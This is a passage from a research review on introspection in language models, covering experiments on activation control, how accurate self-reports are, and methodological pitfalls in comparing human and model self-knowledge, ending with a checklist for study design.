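Aoki and colleagues prevented this strategy in a test in September 2026. They modelled it on experiments in which people try to enlarge a circle on a screen without knowing that its size depends on a particular pattern in their brain activity. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while maximising a score shown after each turn. The score measured a property of the model's activations, such as how positive they were, but the model wasn't told this. In other sessions, the researchers reversed the score or made it random.

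On neutral sentences about films, activations in the middle layer became more positive over time even when the score rewarded negativity. Across four models and three sets of sentences, Aoki and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward 120 times, using either the final activations or the models' own ratings of the sentence. In 45 comparisons, the difference was significant and in the right direction. This is more than chance would produce, but the differences were always less than half a standard deviation and varied a lot between models. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models showed no reliable control.

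Their result suggests, but doesn't directly show, that Li's models succeeded through their choice of words. In October, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) showed this directly in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They had one model write sentences to raise or lower a score computed from a second model's activations. If a model has special access to its own activations, it should be able to move its own score further than another equally skilled model can.

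The researchers used 42 scores, most of them chosen to be hard to guess from the text, and scaled them so that nearly all ordinary sentences fell within a 100-point range. After 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores 24 points more than in sessions with random scores, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own 11 points more. Both models were good at learning which sentences worked, but they moved scores produced from other models' activations by similar amounts, with no detectable difference.

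A model might still control how it processes a sentence, even one it didn't write. To test this, Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, as Aoki had, and inserted it into the model's turn so that the model wrote nothing. Seven of ten models showed no control. In the other three, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B, the score differed by up to 2 points between instructions to raise it and instructions to lower it.

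This small effect is the best evidence so far that a model can use feedback to control its own activations. The sentence never changed, and the researchers subtracted the effect of the instructions by comparing these sessions with ones that showed random scores. The result answers the objection about privileged access for three models, but not the one about second-order representation, which Baldelli and colleagues say they didn't test. A model could adjust its processing in response to a number without representing what the number measures.

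### Do choices and reports have the same cause?

Singh and colleagues think answering the question will ultimately require evidence about a model's internal organisation. Atkinson and colleagues provided some in October 2026, using the models they had trained to choose for fictional characters. They measured how much choosing and reporting had in common, and looked at which layers each relied on.

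In models that reported their preferences accurately, choosing and reporting both depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate models, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored in an early enough layer that the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words can use it.

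The researchers tested this on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. When they trained all 40 of its layers, it learned the preferences but couldn't report them. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. In another test, they switched off all the newly trained parts of a model except those that mattered most for one task, then tried the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than those that didn't to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

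This method helps clarify what a self-report depends on. Researchers could use it to look for a shared cause of a model's reports and choices without checking whether the reports are true, or even being able to read them. A report could also match the model's choices by luck while having a different cause. So far, researchers have tried the method only on simple preferences that they trained into the models.

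A shared cause is also different from the separate monitor that Singh and colleagues would look for, which is a mechanism that an experimenter can separate from the one that does the task. The overlap in Atkinson's accurate models is no evidence of such a monitor. To find one, an experimenter could disable different parts of an accurate model and look for a part whose loss ruins the model's reports but leaves its choices intact.

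## Why human and machine results are hard to compare

Researchers cannot inject a concept into a person's brain and ask whether she noticed it, so comparisons between people and language models have to rely on behaviour. Even behavioural comparisons are hard to make fairly, because a score depends on the test conditions as well as the subject's ability.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured how much testing conditions matter on a simpler task than self-knowledge. They asked people 960 two-option questions about pictures. People got 67 per cent right when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81 per cent right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models given the same questions, 13 outscored the hurried people, but only six outscored the unhurried ones.

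### Performance and competence

Competence is what a subject knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from linguistics and child psychology and applies it to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on something. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

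Allowing for such obstacles can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence of a difference than his failure to speak.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach. An image classifier had confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which looked bizarre, but it could only choose from a fixed list of labels. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

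People and AI systems can get similar scores through different processes. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, studied puzzles in which the solver sees how some coloured grids change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of them and people solved 73 per cent. But about 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. Models read the grids as numbers standing for colours, and some of their rules relied on which number was larger. People saw pictures, so they could not use this shortcut.

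People and AI systems can also get different scores while using similar processes. When o3 had to work from pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent, so it had often understood the puzzle and then failed to produce the answer.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against assuming that a machine lacks an ability because it works differently from a person. A model can add if it has its own general method of addition, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. This argument applies less well to introspection, because most definitions of introspection specify how the subject gets its answer.

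### One model is one participant

Suppose a model keeps its first answer to 75 per cent of 2,000 questions. The usual formula for a 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *N*)

where *q* is the proportion and *N* the number of questions. Here it gives 1.9 percentage points. This is a reasonable guide to how the same model would do on more questions of the same kind, but it contains no information about other models.

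Suppose a researcher tests four more models, and the five rates are 55, 60, 75, 78 and 82 per cent, with an average of 70. If she pools all 10,000 answers, the margin of error is 0.9 points. If she treats each model as one participant, it is about 15 points, because five is a very small sample and the rates differ a lot. Even this understates the uncertainty, because language models aren't independent of one another, as *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out.

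Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds less information than it seems to. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of answers by

1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to one question are. If a model answers 100 questions 20 times each and *ρ* is 0.8, the 2,000 answers carry about as much information as 123 independent ones. The correction can be even larger, since *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* found that GPT-3.5 gave the same answers to some questions about politics and morality on nearly every run.

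Results can also vary with the wording of a question. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appeared in lists of 15 fruits. It was right 61 per cent of the time when the question came before the list and 89 per cent when the list came first. They used 500 lists for each wording, so the ordinary margin of error for the lower figure was only about 4 points. GPT-4 is old, but it is still unsafe to assume that a change in wording is harmless without testing it. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a study in which relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences.

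The best remedy is to test many models with several wordings and calculate the margin of error from the differences between models. With only 11 to 20 models, however, tests that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time give one 8 to 12 per cent of the time, according to *GYROval*. A researcher with one model can still show that at least one language model has an ability, which is often the more interesting claim.

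### Memory and exact reruns

Kumaran and colleagues could hide a model's first answer from it, but a person who has just answered a question usually remembers her answer. A "hidden" condition with people would therefore be a different experiment.

An experimenter can make people's answers harder to remember, for instance by asking for hundreds of similar judgements about clouds of dots and repeating some of them a week later, but people may still remember. The conditions match more closely if both the person and the model have a written record, with the person's answer sheet in front of her and the model's first answer left in its context. The experimenter would then be comparing how the person and the model treat records of their own earlier answers.

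Researchers can also ask a model to make the same decision again with one detail changed and no memory of its first answer. Christian and Mazor did this by deleting race and gender from a scenario and asking again. Fischhoff couldn't make his students forget how a war had ended, so he had to compare different groups.

Comparing two groups of people gives less information than rerunning a model on the same cases. Suppose 40 per cent of people approve a loan when they don't know the applicant's gender, and 60 per cent of a similar group approve it when they do. The information may have changed one person's decision in five, always towards approval. Or it may have changed everybody's, so that the 60 per cent who would have refused now approve and the 40 per cent who would have approved now refuse. The group averages are the same in both cases. Rerunning a model on each application, with and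 without the gender, could show which decisions changed.

One rerun isn't enough if the model's answers vary by chance. When Beger and colleagues ran models three times on the same puzzles, the models' rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55 per cent of the puzzles. Researchers should read the output probabilities or rerun each version many times. To compare models with people, they should also analyse both in the same way, by randomly assigning different questions to each condition, and report the models' exact reruns separately.

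### Logits, percentages and sliders

Researchers use "confidence" to refer to a logit, which is a score inside a model, a percentage stated in text, and the position where a person sets a slider to show how sure they feel. These measures don't necessarily change by similar amounts. For instance, when a model is already nearly certain, a large change in its logits hardly changes the probability.

The choice of measure can also make the task easier. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Hu and Frank, who measured models' grammar in the same two ways as Song, Mahowald and Hu. The models often did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of two sentences than when they asked the models which was better English. To answer the question, a model must judge the sentences explicitly as well as know the grammar. A base model may not even reply in the right format. *Agentic Large Language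 Models* (2026) notes that such a model can fail a test about other people's false beliefs and still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

If a researcher compares a model's probabilities with people's spoken judgements, only the people have to put their knowledge into words. She should use the same wording to ask both for a percentage, and report the model's probabilities as an additional result. She can also use the AUROC, which doesn't require a person's "80" to mean the same as a model's "80".

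### Thinking time

How long people take to decide often indicates how sure they are, and Mazor's Battleship players could imitate the timing of real decisions. Language models have no close equivalent to this signal, because a standard model goes through the same layers for every token, whether the question is easy or hard. A slow reply may only mean that the server is busy.

The length of a reasoning trace could stand in for human decision time, but it also depends on the model's training and on the limit that the operator sets. A long trace may reflect hard work or just wordiness. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat part of its computation before it produces a word. Researchers could count the repetitions such a model needs before its answer settles, which would be a closer equivalent of human decision time. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence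 about someone who needed larger jars for glow sticks because something was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

For ordinary models, it is better to treat time as a variable the experimenter controls. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people and a range of models received matching instructions. With extended reasoning, models matched or exceeded people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but not at sampling it. A single time limit would have hidden this. Reasoning also matters for self-knowledge. The models in Ackerman's game about asking, telling and passing were far better at handling their own ignorance when they could reason first. Experimenters should test people with and without time pressure, test models with several reasoning budgets, and compare how much each improves.

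### Training and instructions

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about psychology. Lin points out that the items of a standard personality questionnaire appear word for word on the web, so a model's answers may reflect training text about the questionnaire. The classic studies of self-knowledge have the same problem. If a model's output lists position as a possible influence on its choice among four pairs of stockings, it may just be repeating text about Nisbett and Wilson's study.

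New material, such as the 400 cities that Kumaran and colleagues invented, helps prevent a model from recognising an experiment. Changing the names in a famous experiment probably isn't enough, because the model may still recognise its structure.

People have an advantage over models when they receive more help with the task. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at grammar in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had seen.

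Fine-tuning, by contrast, favours the model. Binder and colleagues trained their models on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour, which is more practice at self-prediction than any person has had. Such an experiment can show that a model can learn to predict itself, but its score shouldn't be compared with an untrained person's. It is fairest to give people and models the same instructions and practice questions, and to report any fine-tuning results separately.

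### Equal difficulty

A subject's confidence usually follows its correctness more closely on easy questions, so a difference in accuracy can look like a difference in self-knowledge. Giving people and models the same questions doesn't solve this if the questions are easier for one group.

Firestone gives an example from vision. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses once the piece shrinks to a critical size. Researchers chose pieces by testing people, then showed them to machines. The machines seemed to get worse gradually, which the researchers took as a fundamental difference. When Funke and colleagues instead chose pieces by testing a machine, its accuracy collapsed in the same way, so a fair comparison required different pieces for people and machines.

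For judgements of confidence, an experimenter can adjust the questions until every subject gets about 75 per cent right. But different questions may contain different surface cues. For example, the questions a person finds hard might look obscure while those a model finds hard look ordinary, which would make the person seem to know herself better than the model does itself. The experimenter should therefore also use a shared set of questions, and check how well an outside predictor does on each set.

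People and models can be equally accurate on a shared set of questions but miss different ones. In Kang and colleagues' study, strong models sometimes correctly answered questions that most people missed even with unlimited time. Three of the ten benchmarks supplied 76 per cent of these questions, many of which probably depended on details too small to see on the screen. The models' mistakes were spread across many kinds of question.

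### Weak human baselines

Kang and colleagues also checked 101 papers that introduced tests of this kind. Fifty-two gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without stating how many people took the test. On one benchmark, the published human score was 98.95 per cent, but Kang's participants got at most 60.6 per cent right on a sample of its questions, even with only two options. They couldn't zoom in, and the original score was only meant to show that people could do the task. Still, whether a model that scored 80 per cent seemed much worse or much better than people would depend on which human score was used.

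The human baselines for self-knowledge are often tiny. *ConfidenceBench* had one human tester, and Ackerman's game about asking and telling had ten players. If eight people out of ten pass a test, the true rate could plausibly be from 44 to 97 per cent. Most samples consist of adults recruited online. Firestone remarks that a small child would probably score badly on a well-known measure of how brain-like a system's behaviour is, despite having a human brain. Some researchers now use other groups. For example, *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on whole tasks and on individual errors.

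When there is no human baseline, readers tend to imagine an ideal one. Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation", which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* defines as scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence. This is a particular danger here because people overestimate their own self-knowledge. In the first choice-blindness experiment, most participants who had missed every swap said they would notice one.

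Researchers can make human and machine results easier to compare by testing people properly and reporting how they did it. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) gives guidance on doing this in comparisons with machines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks researchers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and how the human test differed from the model's.

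### Is there a subject to compare?

Some philosophers doubt that a language model has a self for a self-model to represent. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues that introspection takes time and so requires a subject who persists throughout. Derek Parfit held that a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and desires that cause one another in the right way. Zakharova finds no such chain in a chatbot. Its replies are separate events, perhaps in different data centres, connected only by the text of the conversation. A chatbot's statements about itself would then be like a fictional character's diary, which can seem introspective although the character doesn't exist.

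However, the experiments mostly concern the network underlying a chatbot, whose parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. Binder and colleagues, for example, asked whether a model could predict its answers in a fresh conversation, and those answers depend on its parameters. A representation of how that network behaves could be accurate or inaccurate whether or not a chatbot is anything like a person. Zakharova could fairly reply that knowledge of a network is self-knowledge only if the network represents it as knowledge of itself.

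Kammerer and Frankish define introspection in a deliberately broad way. A system has to represent states that are in fact its own mental states, but it needn't represent them as mental. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, objects that this definition is too general to define a field of research. Zakharova similarly objects that it would include ordinary self-regulation in systems that clearly don't introspect.

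A subject might also exist only for a moment, while the model computes one token, and introspect within that moment. Human cases give this some support, because a woman with severe amnesia can still say that she is hungry. Zakharova answers with a separate argument from Sydney Shoemaker. If the woman feels hungry, she can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is her or somebody else. But a model that infers its temperature from a sentence it wrote about elephants could make the same inference from another model's sentence, so it could be wrong about whose temperature it is.

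This is a good objection to the temperature experiment, and Song and colleagues' results support it. It applies less clearly to concept injection, where the text is the same with or without an injection. Even there, Lederman and Mahowald found that at many layers Qwen reported an injection in another model about as often as in itself, which looks very much like the mistake Zakharova describes.

Because of this dispute, researchers need to state whose self-model they are testing. In Binder and colleagues' study, models predicted the behaviour of a network. In Plunkett and colleagues' study, they reported the preferences of characters such as Macbeth, and in Ackerman's, they kept track of what a player in a story knew. A person who reports a decision is normally also the one who made it and the one the report describes.

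### Fleming's common psychophysics

In *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), Stephen Fleming proposes using the methods of psychophysics to map introspection in humans, animals and AI. Psychophysics is the study of how judgements depend on measurable features of what a subject perceives, such as the brightness of a light. Fleming was responding to Kammerer and Frankish, whose project requires a way to separate introspection from response biases, such as a habit of giving high ratings, and from the first-order processes that produce the answers.

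In the basic experiment, a subject makes many choices between two options and indicates its confidence in each one, while the experimenter controls how hard the choices are. A person can indicate confidence with a slider. An animal can bet, as Scientific American describes. After choosing, a macaque either takes a small guaranteed snack or gives it up for a large treat that it gets only if its choice was right. Macaques take the risk more often when they are likely to be right, and even rats can learn a version of the task. A language model could state a percentage or bet points.

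The researcher then calculates each subject's ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′. If a woman has a ratio of 0.8 and a language model has 0.6, she made better use of her evidence when judging her answers than the model did. The comparison should hold even if one of them was more cautious or found the questions harder, which are two of the worst problems in existing comparisons of confidence.

This ratio is probably the best common measure available, but it can't establish that a subject has a self-model, because a system with no representation of itself could score a perfect 1. Carruthers's objection to the animal experiments therefore still applies. *Scientific American* likewise concludes that the betting results aren't enough to show metacognition in animals.

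The theory behind *d*′ also assumes that the evidence is noisy. A person may see the same cloud of dots differently on two occasions, but a language model computes essentially the same logits each time it gets the same prompt. The model's noise comes mostly from differences between questions, so an equal ratio might not mean quite the same thing for people and models. The method also covers only confidence, so it gives no common scale for comparing how they predict their behaviour, set information aside or explain their choices.

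### A checklist for a comparable study

Researchers should settle the points below before they collect any data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends registering the plan in advance, including the model version, temperature, prompt variations and analysis.

| Decision | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who the subjects are | Recruit from the population the claim is about, and describe them | Count each model as one participant, and use models from several developers |
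| What the self-model is about | The person herself | The network, a character or a player in a story |
| Questions | New ones, in several wordings | The same ones, after checking that they aren't in the training data |
| Preparation | Instructions, practice questions and feedback | The same material in the prompt, with any fine-tuned models reported separately |
| First answer | On a sheet in front of the person | In the context, with hidden answers as an extra condition |
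| Confidence | A percentage, for at least 100 answers each | A percentage requested in the same words, with output probabilities reported separately |
| Time | With and without time pressure | Without a reasoning trace and with several reasoning budgets |
| Difficulty | A shared set of questions and a set adjusted to about 75 per cent correct | The shared set and a separately adjusted one |
| Conditions | Assign people or questions at random | Assign questions at random, with exact reruns reported separately |
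| Outside predictor | Someone who knows the person's earlier answers | A nearly identical model and a simple classifier, each with the same information |
| Process | Compare which questions people get wrong, and test their stated reasons | Do the same, then edit the reasoning trace or activations |
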